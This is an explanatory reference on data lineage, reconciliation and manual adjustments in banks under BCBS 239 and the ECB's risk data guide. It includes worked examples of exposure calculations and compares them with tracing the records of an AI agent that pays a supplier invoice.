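# Data lineage in banks and the provenance of records made by AI agents

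## Banks' risk data, AI agents and the question of tracing a record

Data lineage is the documented path of a piece of data from capture, through every change, to use. Provenance, which includes lineage, is the record of what produced a piece of data, from what inputs, when, and on whose behalf. Large banks have worked on lineage since the financial crisis that began in 2007, when many could not quickly calculate how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner failed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common standards, published fourteen principles on how banks should aggregate and report risk data. They are usually known by their document number, BCBS 239.

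AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools. It may change a database, pay a bill or write a program, and someone may later need to find out exactly what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it works and afterwards. It adds that long chains of actions may be difficult to reconstruct later.

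### Why banks could not add up their exposures in 2008

An exposure is the amount a bank could lose if another party fails to pay. A large bank usually has more than one exposure to another large firm. One subsidiary may have lent the firm money, a second may hold its bonds, and a third may have derivatives with it (contracts whose value depends on some other price). To get a total, staff have to find every record that concerns the firm, recognise that several differently spelled names belong to one group, and put the amounts on a common basis. To get a net figure as well, they also have to subtract what the bank owes the firm.

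In early 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of financial supervisors from seven countries, asked twenty global institutions to assess their own risk management. The group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reports that many could not total their exposures to other institutions within hours. One firm could do it for a single large counterparty (the other side of a financial contract) within a day, but at times in autumn 2008 it needed the same information on a dozen or more. Two-thirds of the firms said they only partly met the recommendation to estimate such exposures within hours, and the true position was probably worse, since the supervisors judged the self-assessments too positive overall.

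Much of the trouble came from banks buying other banks and keeping the acquired systems running. As a result, one firm had two systems for the same business, and another left certain products out of its totals. Staff filled the gaps by hand. At some firms, trades outside the main exposure model made up a disproportionately large share of the measured risk.

Money and priorities mattered too. The Senior Supervisors Group (2010), in *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure*, described firms that built the risk systems for a new product a few months or a few years after the product's other systems. Two years after the worst of the crisis, some firms still needed days or weeks to aggregate their exposures accurately and completely, and few could do it within one business day.

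When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, its counterparties struggled to work out how much it owed them. Lehman had $800 billion of privately negotiated derivatives with thousands of counterparties, according to a speech by Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability (Haldane (2012), *Towards a common financial language*). Lehman was a group of separate companies, and they did not all meet the same fate. On 15 September the holding company filed for bankruptcy in the United States and the London broker-dealer went into administration; two days later Barclays announced a deal to buy the American broker-dealer. A bank therefore needed to know which Lehman company owed it money, but few could split their data that way because they had designed their systems around business lines. It took Lehman's counterparties quite some time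 even to calculate their exposure to the group as a whole, according to Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017).

Haldane noted that in the months before Lehman collapsed, even its own directors received reports that mistakenly left out a $6 billion commercial property exposure.

Banks had records of nearly every loan and trade, but staff could not combine the records from different systems in time for anyone to act on the total.

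### What the Basel Committee asked for

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, called in November 2011 for supervisory expectations on data aggregation. The Basel Committee consulted on a draft in June 2012 and issued the final text, *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, on 9 January 2013. The first eleven principles concern banks and the last three concern their supervisors.

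| Group | Principle | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and infrastructure | 1. Governance | The board and senior management approve the arrangements for risk data, pay for them and know their limits |
| | 2. Data architecture and IT infrastructure | Systems support aggregation and reporting in a crisis as well as in normal times |
| Aggregation | 3. Accuracy and integrity | The bank produces reliable risk data, largely by automated means |
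| | 4. Completeness | The bank captures all material risk data across the group and can break it down by business line, legal entity, industry, region and so on |
| | 5. Timeliness | The bank produces up-to-date totals quickly enough for the risk in question |
| | 6. Adaptability | The bank can answer unplanned requests, including those from supervisors |
| Reporting | 7. Accuracy | Reports convey the data exactly, and staff reconcile and validate them |
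| | 8. Comprehensiveness | Reports cover all material areas of risk |
| | 9. Clarity and usefulness | Readers can understand the reports and base decisions on them |
| | 10. Frequency | The board and senior management set how often reports appear, with more in a crisis |
| | 11. Distribution | Reports reach the right people and stay confidential |
| Supervision | 12. Review | Supervisors periodically evaluate compliance with the first eleven principles |
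| | 13. Remedial actions and supervisory measures | Supervisors have, and use, the means to make a bank correct its deficiencies |
| | 14. Home/host cooperation | Supervisors in different countries work together on cross-border banks |

The Committee set no fixed deadline in hours and no permitted error rate. How fast a bank must produce a figure depends on how quickly the risk can change, and in a crisis the bank may need some positions within the same day. The Committee expected a bank to be able, for example, to quickly add up its credit exposure to a given list of countries on a given date, across all its business lines. Supervisors may test a bank by sending it a request like this with a short deadline, which is known as a fire drill. The Committee also wanted controls over risk data to be as strong as those over accounting data, which was a demanding standard because many banks still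 assembled their risk figures in spreadsheets.

The timetable applied first to global systemically important banks, whose failure the Financial Stability Board thinks could damage the world's financial system. The Board had named 30 of them in 2011 and 2012, according to the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2013), and these banks had until January 2016 to comply. Banks that joined the list later had three years from the date they joined. The Committee "strongly suggested" that national supervisors also apply the principles to banks that matter mainly to their own country's economy, again with three years to comply. Supervisors could extend the principles to smaller banks in proportion to their size and complexity.

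Under the 2013 text, global banks "must" meet the principles, but the Basel Committee had no power to compel them. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force and depend on its members' commitments. The charter also separates standards, which members should write into national law within a set period, from guidelines, which supplement the standards. The Committee classes BCBS 239 as guidelines. A footnote in its *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) acknowledges that some countries never put the principles into their national rules, although they all support adoption. A bank is therefore bound only as far as its national authorities have chosen to bind it. Where they have done so, the supervisor can order the bank to fix its shortcomings, call in outside reviewers, demand extra capital or limit the bank's growth. Even so, only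 two of the 31 banks in the 2023 report complied with every principle.

### An agent at work

*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, an Inside Privacy summary of that report by a law firm, describes AI agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to carry out real-world tasks.

A clerk at a British manufacturer tells an agent to pay a Dutch supplier's overdue invoice and let the supplier know. The agent's language model first requests a search of the firm's mailbox. The surrounding software runs the search and returns an email with an invoice for €12,400. The model then requests the matching purchase order from a database and finds that the amounts agree. It writes and runs a few lines of code to convert the sum into pounds, adds an entry to the ledger, sends a payment instruction to the firm's bank and emails the supplier. Finally, it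 gives the clerk a short report of what it has done.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task. This run starts with the clerk's instruction and ends with that closing report. Each request to other software is a tool call, and this run has six: the mailbox search, the database query, the code, the ledger entry, the payment and the email. The trace is the stored record of the run. It contains the instructions, the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and the messages.

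Tool calls deserve the most attention because through them a model's text has effects elsewhere. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, a call can read private data, change an outside system, send a message, run code or set off something irreversible. The survey argues that a proper record of a call must include the tool's name, the values passed to it, the result, and any later steps that used the result. In the example, the record of those later steps would connect the invoice in the mailbox to the sum that left the bank account.

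The clerk's agent has produced a database entry, a program, a payment, a message and a report, and each is in a different place. As at a bank in 2008, the records exist but the connections between them are uncertain. The agent's trace is the obvious way to connect them. Engineers can also arrange the trace as a provenance graph, in which labelled links such as "used" and "generated" join items and steps.

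How much a trace contains depends on who designed the logging. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, stores the model's identity, the user's original request, the prompt the model actually received, the tools with their inputs and responses, changes in the surrounding systems, the final answer and, where available, the model's reasoning. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) goes further in some respects. It saves the complete text assembled for the model before each step, so a researcher can look up what the model was given instead of guessing from the result. It also saves both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, since the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model. Both are research tools built for testing agents, and they show what it is possible to log but are not evidence of what an ordinary company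 keeps.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists 30 AI agent products that are already widely used. They are of three kinds: chat assistants with tools, agents for businesses, and agents that operate a web browser.

### Four questions about a record

Suppose the supplier complains a week later that no money has arrived. The agent had paid the bank account given in the emailed invoice, but the manufacturer's supplier file listed a different account. An auditor will want to answer four questions about this payment, and the same four would apply to a doubtful figure in a bank's risk report. This reference examines how far each question can be answered for banks and for agents.

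An auditor needs to know what the bank or the agent did and which data it used. For the payment, the auditor has to trace the bank transfer back to the email that supplied the account number. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for records that connect the user's request, the retrieved data, the tool calls, any human approval and the final action in one recoverable chain. In a bank, data lineage serves this purpose, and the Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) still describes it as a challenging part of BCBS 239.

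The Basel Committee expects banks to document and explain how they aggregate data. Where a bank uses expert judgement in place of missing figures, it should set out its process and criteria clearly enough for an independent reviewer to follow. In the agent's case, the auditor can see that it used the emailed account number, but would also like to know why, and whether it took the email for a genuine change of details or overlooked the mismatch. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a set of design patterns for agent software, states that an audit trail must record why an agent acted as well as what happened. In the paper's own sample code, however, the entry written just before an action contains the time, the session, the action's name and its phase, with no field for a reason.

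*Is the account complete, and has anyone altered it?* The Basel Committee defines integrity as the freedom of risk data from unauthorised alteration or manipulation that would compromise its accuracy, completeness and reliability. Omissions can do as much harm as alterations, as the property exposure missing from Lehman's board reports showed. They are also harder to notice. If the agent checked the supplier file but the log lacks that call, the trace looks the same as one from a run in which it never checked. The *Singapore Consensus* ties auditability to tamper-evidence, meaning that the record is stored so that later changes can be detected.

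The Basel Committee wants banks to assign responsibility for the quality of risk data to named roles in both the business and the IT functions. The business owner, for instance, has to ensure that the front office enters data correctly and keeps it current. The agent's payment involves the clerk who gave the instruction, the manufacturer that deployed the agent, the company that sold it and the developer of the model. More parties are involved when agents delegate to one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of one agent asking another to delete a file, and recommends logging the identity of the agent that asked, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. Such a log would help an auditor establish who asked for what, and with whose permission, but it could not settle whether the clerk, the manufacturer or the seller of the software should bear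 the loss of €12,400.

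## Data lineage: how a bank traces a figure back to its source

Suppose a bank's risk report gives its exposure to a shipping group as €140 million, against an internal limit of €150 million. The bank has lent the group €120 million and has derivatives with it worth $55 million, or €50 million at 1.10 dollars per euro. It also holds €30 million of collateral, meaning assets it can sell if the group fails to pay. The exposure in millions of euros is therefore 120 + 50 − 30 = 140. Anyone who doubts such a total has to find out where each figure came from and how it was changed before it reached the report.

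The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, set out what it expects of their risk data in its *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (May 2024). The guide defines data lineage as "information about the movement and transformation of data from front (capture) to end". Capture is the point where data enters the bank's systems on the business side. One respondent to the ECB's consultation on the guide asked whether a bank could leave out the sales staff who first enter the data and rely on a later check by the back office. The ECB said no in its *Feedback statement on responses to the public consultation*. The lineage of the €120 million therefore starts where lending staff record the loans, before the risk department receives a balance.

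The guide gives six uses for lineage. Applied to the shipping group, a bank could use it to:

- judge whether it has enough data quality checks, and has them in the right places, such as the point where someone types in the value of the collateral;
- find out which definitions depend on one another, so that the risk department hears about it if the lending department changes what it counts as an outstanding balance;
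- make sure that data still fits the reporting definitions after a system has loaded or transformed it, as when dollars become euros;
- find the data for an unplanned request, such as the bank's exposure to all shipping companies;
- trace an error back to its source quickly;
- let outside reviewers follow the figure for themselves.

### Systems, tables and attributes

A bank can document the same route in more or less detail. A system-level map of the €140 million shows a loan system, a trading system, an exchange-rate feed and a spreadsheet in which staff value the collateral. Arrows run from each of these to a central risk database, and from there to the report.

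A table-level map names the tables inside those systems. It shows that the exposure table draws on the loan, derivatives, exchange-rate and collateral tables, and on a customer table that lists the companies in the shipping group.

The ECB expects lineage at the level of the data attribute. An attribute describes a piece of data, such as its meaning, type or format, and banks often store attributes as the columns of a table. The data element is the information itself. *Bridging RDARR and credit risk models* (Di Maria, Frasca and Girardi, 2026) gives the example of a column headed "Exposure Amount". A value of €1,000,000 in that column is a data element. Its attributes include the unit (euros), the format (two decimal places) and the business meaning (the total outstanding exposure to a counterparty on the reporting date). Di Maria, Frasca and Girardi work at the Italian bank UniCredit but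 wrote in a personal capacity.

At attribute level, the lineage of the €140 million also contains the rule that the calculation applies to each column:

| Data | Location | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group identifier | Customer table, "group ID" column | Select the rows that belong to the shipping group | – |
| Loan balance | Loan table, "outstanding balance" column, in euros | Add up the selected rows | €120m |
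| Exchange rate | Rates table, "dollars per euro" column | Take the closing rate on the reporting date | 1.10 |
| Derivative value | Derivatives table, "market value" column, in dollars | Add up the selected rows and divide by the exchange rate | $55m ÷ 1.10 = €50m |
| Collateral value | Staff spreadsheet, then collateral table, "value" column, in euros | Add up the selected rows | €30m |
| Exposure | Exposure table, "net exposure" column, in euros | Loans plus derivatives minus collateral | €140m |

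Now suppose that the supplier of the exchange rate starts quoting euros per dollar instead of dollars per euro. The column then holds 0.909 instead of 1.10. The calculation still divides by it, so the $55 million becomes €60.5 million and the exposure rises to €150.5 million, just over the limit. The system-level and table-level maps stay the same. With attribute-level lineage, an analyst can look up the rule, see that it needs a rate in dollars per euro, and find the fault by comparing that with the rate now in the column.

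Several German and cooperative banking bodies asked the ECB to confirm that they could keep documenting only the data flows between systems. The ECB refused, saying that system-level lineage does not serve the purposes for which it wants lineage. Di Maria and colleagues agree from the bank's perspective, arguing that staff have trouble repairing errors and auditors have trouble giving assurance when the documentation covers systems but leaves out the transformation rules.

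The ECB also expects the documentation to cover every manual step, any applications that staff have built for themselves, the quality checks at each stage, and who owns the data and the systems. In the example, the documentation should therefore include the collateral spreadsheet, which is easy to forget because no IT department runs it.

Lineage of this kind describes the route the bank's data takes every time the report runs. To reproduce the €140 million for a particular day, an analyst also needs the balances, exchange rate and version of the calculation used that day.

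### How a bank builds lineage

Few banks could document every column they hold, so a bank first chooses which figures to trace. The ECB lets each bank define its own key risk indicators, but they must include the measures the bank uses to set and monitor how much risk it is willing to take, along with other key indicators in its main reports and models. The exposure to the shipping group would be a natural candidate because the bank compares it with a limit.

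Staff then work back from each indicator to its critical data elements. The ECB defines these as data elements that go into calculating the indicator and directly or significantly affect its value, or the technical routine of calculating and reporting it. In the example, these are the five inputs in the table, which do not include the group's postal address. The group identifier adds nothing to the sum, but it is critical because a subsidiary's loans drop out of the total if its identifier is missing.

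The word "significant" leaves room for judgement, and a shorter list of critical data elements means less work for the bank. Among other measures, Di Maria and colleagues propose that auditors use the ratio of critical data elements to all data elements in a process, which could help expose a suspiciously short list.

The bank's departments also have to agree on what their terms mean. The bank's exposure to the shipping group is €170 million before subtracting collateral. One department could report €170 million as "exposure" and another €140 million, and both would be right by their own definitions. In its 2013 principles, the Basel Committee made a "dictionary" of concepts a precondition for accurate aggregation. It also asked for single identifiers or uniform names for customers, counterparties, accounts and legal entities.

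Di Maria and colleagues divide this work between a glossary, which explains each business term in language anyone in the bank can follow, and a data dictionary, which links the term, as a particular process uses it, to the physical column and to the calculation that column feeds. They warn that a broad term like "Exposure Amount" can mislead because there are several kinds of exposure. They suggest narrower entries such as "Regulatory Exposure Amount" and "Accounting (IFRS9) Exposure Amount" (IFRS 9 is the accounting standard for financial instruments).

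The Basel Committee's 2023 progress report describes a bank that built a dictionary for its whole group. The dictionary classifies business concepts and their logical and physical attributes in one consistent scheme, and it contains an inventory of the key data elements. The bank put several working arrangements around it:

- Quality controls and reasonableness checks cover all key outputs.
- Staff document any known limitation in the data, and any material adjustment that someone made later than the source, and they review these in monthly meetings.
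- The producers of reports have service agreements with the data owners, the functions that answer for the data, about what they will deliver.
- The bank has written down how quickly and how often it needs the data, both in normal times and in a crisis, and tracks its performance on a central platform.
- It regularly reconsiders which data elements belong in the inventory.

A second bank in the same report began by listing its reporting processes and the technology behind them to find the data flows and bottlenecks. It then upgraded its main system to collect individual transactions from its subsidiaries. The main difficulties were creating a common dictionary that worked for both the whole group and each subsidiary, and paying for technology that could handle so much data. The bank can now aggregate its subsidiaries' transaction-level data at group level.

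According to the Committee, banks with integrated data dictionaries and architecture have more accurate and complete data and aggregate it faster. The report's cases are anonymous, and supervisors picked them as illustrations. The report gives no error rates or delivery times from before and after the work, so the cases are better evidence of how a bank can do the work than of how much it gains.

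Once the terms are settled, the bank can record the mappings, meaning which column feeds which and by what rule. Analysts can do this by hand from system documentation, descriptions of the interfaces between systems, and existing mapping tables, or the bank can run software that scans the code that moves its data. If an instruction divides "market value" by "dollars per euro" and writes the result to "value in euros", for example, the scanner can extract two inputs, an output and a rule. The bank can repeat the scan whenever the code changes. But the scan would miss the judgement that went into the collateral spreadsheet and could not establish whether dividing was correct, so the bank would still need people to fill these gaps.

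Once the route is documented, staff can decide where to put the checks. Di Maria and colleagues propose that the IT side test the raw data for missing values, duplicates, figures outside a permitted range and unexpected changes in the number of records. The data owner would then look for patterns that make no business sense, such as a sudden shift in the distribution of a variable. Most of a bank's credit models use the same raw data, so the bank can run these checks once for all of them.

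The map starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished. When a bank launches a product or takes over another bank, the ECB expects it to assess the effect on its data architecture and update the dictionary or the lineage. Current lineage also helps staff prepare for a change. If the exchange-rate supplier announces its new format in advance, they can follow the column forwards and list every report that divides by it. The ECB's *Report on the Thematic Review on effective risk data aggregation* (2018) cites as good practice that some banks mapped their critical data points and then recertified them continually.

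A bank can also measure whether its lineage works. The ECB expects banks to keep a register of data quality problems and their causes, and Di Maria and colleagues suggest calculating the share of those problems that staff can trace to the root cause using the lineage documentation. In their example, a bank registers 120 problems in a quarter and can fully trace 96, a ratio of 80%. This is a more practical test than counting completed diagrams, but the ratio will be too high if the bank leaves hard-to-trace problems off the register. Di Maria and colleagues therefore want auditors to check whether the register is complete.

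### The dispute over lineage on demand

The ECB consulted on its draft guide from July to October 2023 and received 308 comments. The draft called for complete and up-to-date lineage for all risk indicators and metrics within its scope. The European Banking Federation, a trade association, replied that larger banks could not achieve and maintain this for all their data because they have hundreds of sources and reports, with many-to-many links between them. It thought complete lineage was possible only at the level of architectural diagrams.

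It proposed working in layers. A bank would keep a current overview of its systems, how they connect and the order in which data passes through them. If an error or a crisis required staff to trace a particular element, they would piece together its detailed route from system documentation, interface descriptions and mapping tables. In the example, the bank would always know that the trading system feeds the risk database, but would look up the division by 1.10 only when somebody asked.

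The ECB agreed that the overview should exist. It conceded on scope by limiting the detailed layer to key risk indicators and their critical data elements, and amended the guide to make this clear. The final text is stricter about detail, however, and requires lineage down to the level of the attribute. The ECB also refused to let banks produce the detailed layer only on request, because doing so takes time and effort that a bank can least spare in a crisis. When told that complete lineage was impossible for a large bank, the ECB answered that a bank's capabilities should be in proportion to its size and complexity. It also declined to allow extra time for building an integrated data architecture, because banks had known the Basel principles since 2013.

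The Federation's feasibility objection was strongest against lineage for *all* data, and limiting the scope weakens it considerably. But the key indicators of a large international bank still draw on a great many systems. In its answer about proportion, the ECB gave its view of what such a bank ought to be able to do, but no evidence that the task is manageable. Neither side estimated the cost in this exchange. The many-to-many links make the map tangled, but they also mean that the documentation for a single item, such as the exchange-rate column, serves every report that uses it.

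The ECB has the stronger argument on timing, because several of its six uses for lineage are preventive. A bank needs a lineage map before something goes wrong if it is to decide where to put its checks or warn a column's users that the format is about to change. Lineage on demand also depends on complete and correct underlying documents, and the ECB had reason to doubt that banks would have them. In its thematic review, begun in 2016, it had examined how 25 banks managed two pieces of credit-risk data from the original source onwards. The ECB reported from the review as a whole that audit trails were missing for some areas of risk, and that manual processes sometimes made it hard to trace a problem to its root cause.

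The banks' proposal remains reasonable for figures outside the key indicators, because the guide does not call for standing lineage for them and a delay of a few days may do little harm.

Banks can reconstruct a figure's lineage after the fact only because their calculations are so repetitive. The code that produced last month's €140 million is probably still in use, and an analyst can read it. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody could tell from the software's documentation that the agent in the earlier example took the account number from an email. That link may be lost unless the surrounding software logged the step when it happened, so the case against relying on lineage on demand is stronger for agents than for banks.

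### Why lineage is still hard

In 2023 the Basel Committee found that several of the world's largest banks still lacked a common set of definitions and complete lineage. Its January 2026 newsletter, which draws on meetings with supervisors and the industry, lists the remaining obstacles. These include old systems, data spread across many separate places, and data routes that change while staff are documenting them. Banks also have trouble finding suitable products to buy, and both mapping the lineage and keeping the map current take a lot of resources.

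According to the Committee, new technologies such as AI had made no material difference by 2023 and adoption was still at an early stage in January 2026, although banks regularly told supervisors that these technologies could discover data flows, draw them and maintain the lineage. In 2023 the Committee gave one reason for the limited effect: many banks lack data of good enough quality to begin with. A tool could map the route of the collateral value perfectly even if the value itself were wrong.

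The tools also need funding, which the Committee suggests a bank can secure by showing business benefits such as lower costs and greater efficiency. That may be difficult because, according to the ECB's guide, banks rarely keep systematic records of what poor data costs them.

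## Reconciliation: how a bank checks one record against another

An analyst can use lineage to trace each part of the shipping group's €140 million exposure, but would not learn from it that lending staff have not yet recorded one of the loans.

To find an error like this, the bank needs a second record of the same loans. The Basel Committee defines reconciliation as "comparing items or outcomes and explaining the differences". Explaining is usually harder than comparing, since software can subtract one total from another, but the bank has not reconciled them until someone knows why they differ.

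### A difference of €4 million

The general ledger is the bank's main accounting record, from which it prepares its financial statements. On the reporting date, the ledger shows loans of €124 million to the shipping group, while the risk system shows €120 million. The bank tolerates a difference of up to 1% of the ledger figure, or €1.24 million. The difference is €4 million, so it is a break and someone has to explain it.

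Staff cannot tell from the totals alone which loan is causing the difference, so they match the two records loan by loan and find a €4 million loan that appears only in the ledger. They then use lineage to trace both records back to their sources. The bank paid out the loan on the afternoon of the reporting date, and its payment system posted the amount to the ledger straight away. Lending staff entered the loan in the loan system the next morning, after the risk database had copied the balances. With the late loan included, the exposure is 124 + 50 − 30 = €144 million. That is still below the €150 million limit, but it leaves the bank €6 million of room instead of €10 million.

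Matching individual loans also catches errors that cancel out. If the risk system had omitted the €4 million loan and counted another loan of €4 million twice, both totals would have been €124 million.

Some differences are legitimate. The ledger might include €1 million of interest that the group owes but has not yet paid, while the risk system counts only the sum lent. Staff would record that €1 million as a difference in definition and look for the cause of the rest of the gap. Accountants and risk managers measure loans for different purposes, so a bank may never eliminate such differences. The Basel Committee accepts that a bank may have several data models, provided it has robust automated reconciliation between them.

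### What supervisors expect

The Basel Committee wants banks to reconcile their risk data with its sources, including accounting records where appropriate, and then to reconcile their finished risk reports with the risk data. The second check would catch an error such as mistyping the €140 million in a paper for the board. A bank also needs an inventory of the rules it uses to validate figures, such as the rule that exposure equals loans plus derivatives minus collateral. It should report and explain any data errors it finds.

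The ECB is more specific in its 2024 guide. It expects banks to check key risk indicators and their critical data elements from the system where data enters the bank through to the final report, with automation where appropriate. These checks have to cover at least accuracy and integrity, completeness, and timeliness. Banks should also periodically reconcile their data with accounting and finance records, any external sources they use, and the data behind their models. Top management should regularly receive measures of data quality and an analysis of how it affects risk measurement.

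The guide also describes what belongs in the register of data problems. For the late loan, an entry might look like this:

| What the register should contain | Entry for the late loan |
|---|---|
| Severity | Above tolerance, but the exposure is within its limit |
| Root cause | Staff entered the loan the morning after the bank paid it out |
| Effect in figures, if the error is material or severe | Exposure €4 million too low |
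| Who has to fix it, and how to escalate it | Head of loan administration; chief risk officer if it happens again |
| Deadline | End of next quarter |
| Date of the effective fix, with evidence | Open until three month-ends have passed without a late entry |

Correcting the total takes a minute, but the entry stays open much longer because the bank still has to change the practice that caused the delay. Otherwise, the same break will probably return at the next month-end.

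The guide is not legally binding. Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt (2026), in *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations*, explain that the supervisor should not take action solely because a bank departs from an ECB guide. The supervisor has to connect its concern to the law and to a risk at that bank. In June 2026 the ECB announced that it was revising the guide, mainly to clarify its expectations on scope and data architecture, and that it expected to publish the new text in the fourth quarter.

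### How large a difference to tolerate

A bank that investigated every cent of difference between its records would spend much of its time on rounding and on payments still in transit. Some figures are also estimates. The bank values its derivatives with the shipping group at $55 million, but the group might arrive at $54 million with an equally reasonable model. The Basel Committee accepts approximations in risk reports and asks banks to decide in advance how reliable those approximations need to be.

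For accuracy in general, the Committee points to the accounting concept of materiality, under which an error matters if it could influence the decisions of someone who uses the report. A fixed percentage is a crude way to apply this concept. An error of €1.24 million is unlikely to affect a decision when the exposure is €140 million, but at €149 million it could hide a breach of the bank's limit. The level at which staff compare the records also matters. If the bank applied its 1% tolerance only to the total of a €40 billion loan book, €400 million could go unexplained, almost three times its exposure to the shipping group.

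In its 2018 review, the ECB found that some banks had set their tolerances arbitrarily, and that differences within them could still hinder sound decisions. Better banks chose tolerances that kept the figures usable for decisions even when a difference fell just inside them. The bank in the example could keep 1% as its general tolerance and use a smaller one for any customer close to a limit.

### When both records contain the same mistake

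Reconciliation revealed the late loan because the payment system and the lending staff had recorded it separately. The Basel definition does not mention independence, but comparing two records proves very little if they are not independent.

Suppose an outside valuer has cut the value of the group's collateral from €30 million to €20 million, and the staff who maintain the collateral spreadsheet have overlooked the new certificate. The risk system copies the old €30 million from the spreadsheet, and so does the accounting department, which uses it to estimate how much the bank might lose on its loans. The two records agree, but the true exposure is 124 + 50 − 20 = €154 million, which is over the limit. Staff would find the mistake only by comparing the spreadsheet with the valuer's certificate.

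Independence conflicts to some extent with another of the supervisors' aims, which is fewer sources of data. In 2018 the ECB praised banks that used the same transaction data as the main source, or preferably the only source, for accounting and regulatory reporting, so that the figures agreed "by design". It had seen separate systems lead to duplicated infrastructure, expensive reconciliation and a higher risk of error. But if the bank in the example had drawn both its ledger and its risk data from the loan system, both would have shown €120 million and nobody would have noticed the missing loan.

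When a bank merges its sources, it removes differences that arise in copying, but it also loses a check on what its staff enter. It has to find a second record elsewhere, such as in payment records, signed contracts or statements from its counterparties. Similarly, an auditor who doubts an AI agent's log would want a record from a system the agent doesn't control.

### Manual adjustments and spreadsheets

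Suppose the risk report is due before the risk database can load the late loan. An analyst adds €4 million by hand to the spreadsheet that staff use to prepare the report. The resulting total of €144 million is correct, but a colleague who follows the documented lineage will arrive at €140 million and won't know where the other €4 million came from. The Basel Committee calls steps like this manual workarounds.

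An adjustment can also stay in place after it is no longer needed. By the next report, the loan system contains the late loan, so the loans come to €124 million without the adjustment. If nobody has deleted the analyst's €4 million, the report shows 124 + 4 + 50 − 30 = €148 million instead of €144 million. A more serious problem arises if an analyst in a hurry adds €4 million to make the risk figure match the ledger without finding the missing loan. This removes the break from the list even though the break was the only sign that something was wrong.

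Anyone with access to a spreadsheet can type a number over a formula, and an ordinary spreadsheet may keep no reliable record of the old value, who changed it or why. In 2018 the ECB traced many reconciliation errors in banks' capital figures to extensive manual work, and said that heavy use of Excel made the process more complex and error-prone.

The Basel Committee does not want banks to abolish manual work, because some steps require professional judgement. It does expect a bank to document each workaround and to explain why it is appropriate, how much the accuracy of the total depends on it, and what the bank will do to reduce its effect. The ECB gives examples of the controls it has in mind:

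- A second person checks the change, under what banks call the four-eyes principle.
- Staff document the change rigorously and log any value they override.
- Someone with the authority to do so signs off the result.

The ECB regards these controls as temporary. If a manual step materially affects data quality, the bank should eventually move it into a system that IT staff control and that keeps an audit trail.

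At the better banks in the ECB's 2018 review, the log recorded the reason for each change and who requested, made and approved it. For the analyst's €4 million adjustment, a useful reason would include the loan number. The approver could then look up the payment, and colleagues would know to delete the adjustment once that loan appeared in the system. Approval is a much weaker check if the approver sees only that the two totals now agree.

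Banks use the term end-user computing for spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves. The ECB expects a bank to keep an overview of these tools and to apply its normal data quality rules to them. The good practices in its 2018 review included restricting access to such tools, dividing duties between people, and keeping test versions separate from live ones. Banks also ranked their manual interventions by complexity and relevance, which helps them decide where to tighten controls first.

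This has meant a good deal of work. The Association of German Banks' *Position Paper on understanding, interpreting and opportunities in implementing the RDARR Guide* (2026) names end-user computing, along with scope and lineage, as a topic on which the ECB's more detailed requirements led banks to reassess their data management. (RDARR stands for risk data aggregation and risk reporting.)

One bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 report replaced much of its manual work. It integrated data across the group and introduced consistent definitions. It then needed fewer workarounds to combine its subsidiaries' figures. To do this, it had to review all its operational processes and substantially change its corporate culture.

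Few banks can do this everywhere at once. The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter suggests that banks consider compensating controls for weaknesses that remain. In general, this means treating a figure more cautiously when the process behind it has known shortcomings. For example, while the €4 million break is unexplained, the bank could use the ledger's higher figure and tell the board it has done so. The ECB applies similar reasoning to capital, the bank's own funds for absorbing losses. If poor data might lead a bank to underestimate its risks, it should add a margin when it calculates how much capital it needs.

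### Daily checks and fast-moving exposures

Another bank in the Basel Committee's 2023 report built central systems for its risk data and reconciles them every day with their supporting systems. It moves data into the central systems in a controlled way, and data officers in each business area sign off the key risk data elements. Executives can follow the migration by type of risk and by business area. The work was still under way at the time of the report, and automated controls were replacing manual ones as the bank retired its old systems.

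A daily comparison limits how long an error can go unnoticed, but the choice of records matters as much as the frequency. If a bank checks its central database against the systems that supply it, the comparison mainly tests whether the data arrived intact. In the shipping example, the central database and the loan system would both have shown €120 million on the reporting date, so the bank would still have needed the ledger to find the late loan.

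Daily checks may also be too slow for counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a trade fails before paying what it owes. Exposures in derivatives trading can grow quickly when markets move. Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 and left several large banks with billions of dollars in losses. The Basel Committee cites the collapse as an example of why banks need accurate, comprehensive and timely risk figures. It then describes the controls at one bank but doesn't say whether that bank had dealt with Archegos.

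The bank combines reconciliation with variance analysis, in which staff look for unusual changes in a figure and explain them. The two methods can catch different errors. If the exchange-rate supplier reverses its quotation, as in the earlier example, and the ledger and the risk system both use its rate, both would value the derivatives at €60.5 million instead of €50 million. Reconciliation would find no difference, but variance analysis would flag the one-day jump of 21%. Variance analysis would not flag the outdated collateral value, because that value has not changed, so the bank would still need the valuer's certificate to catch that error.

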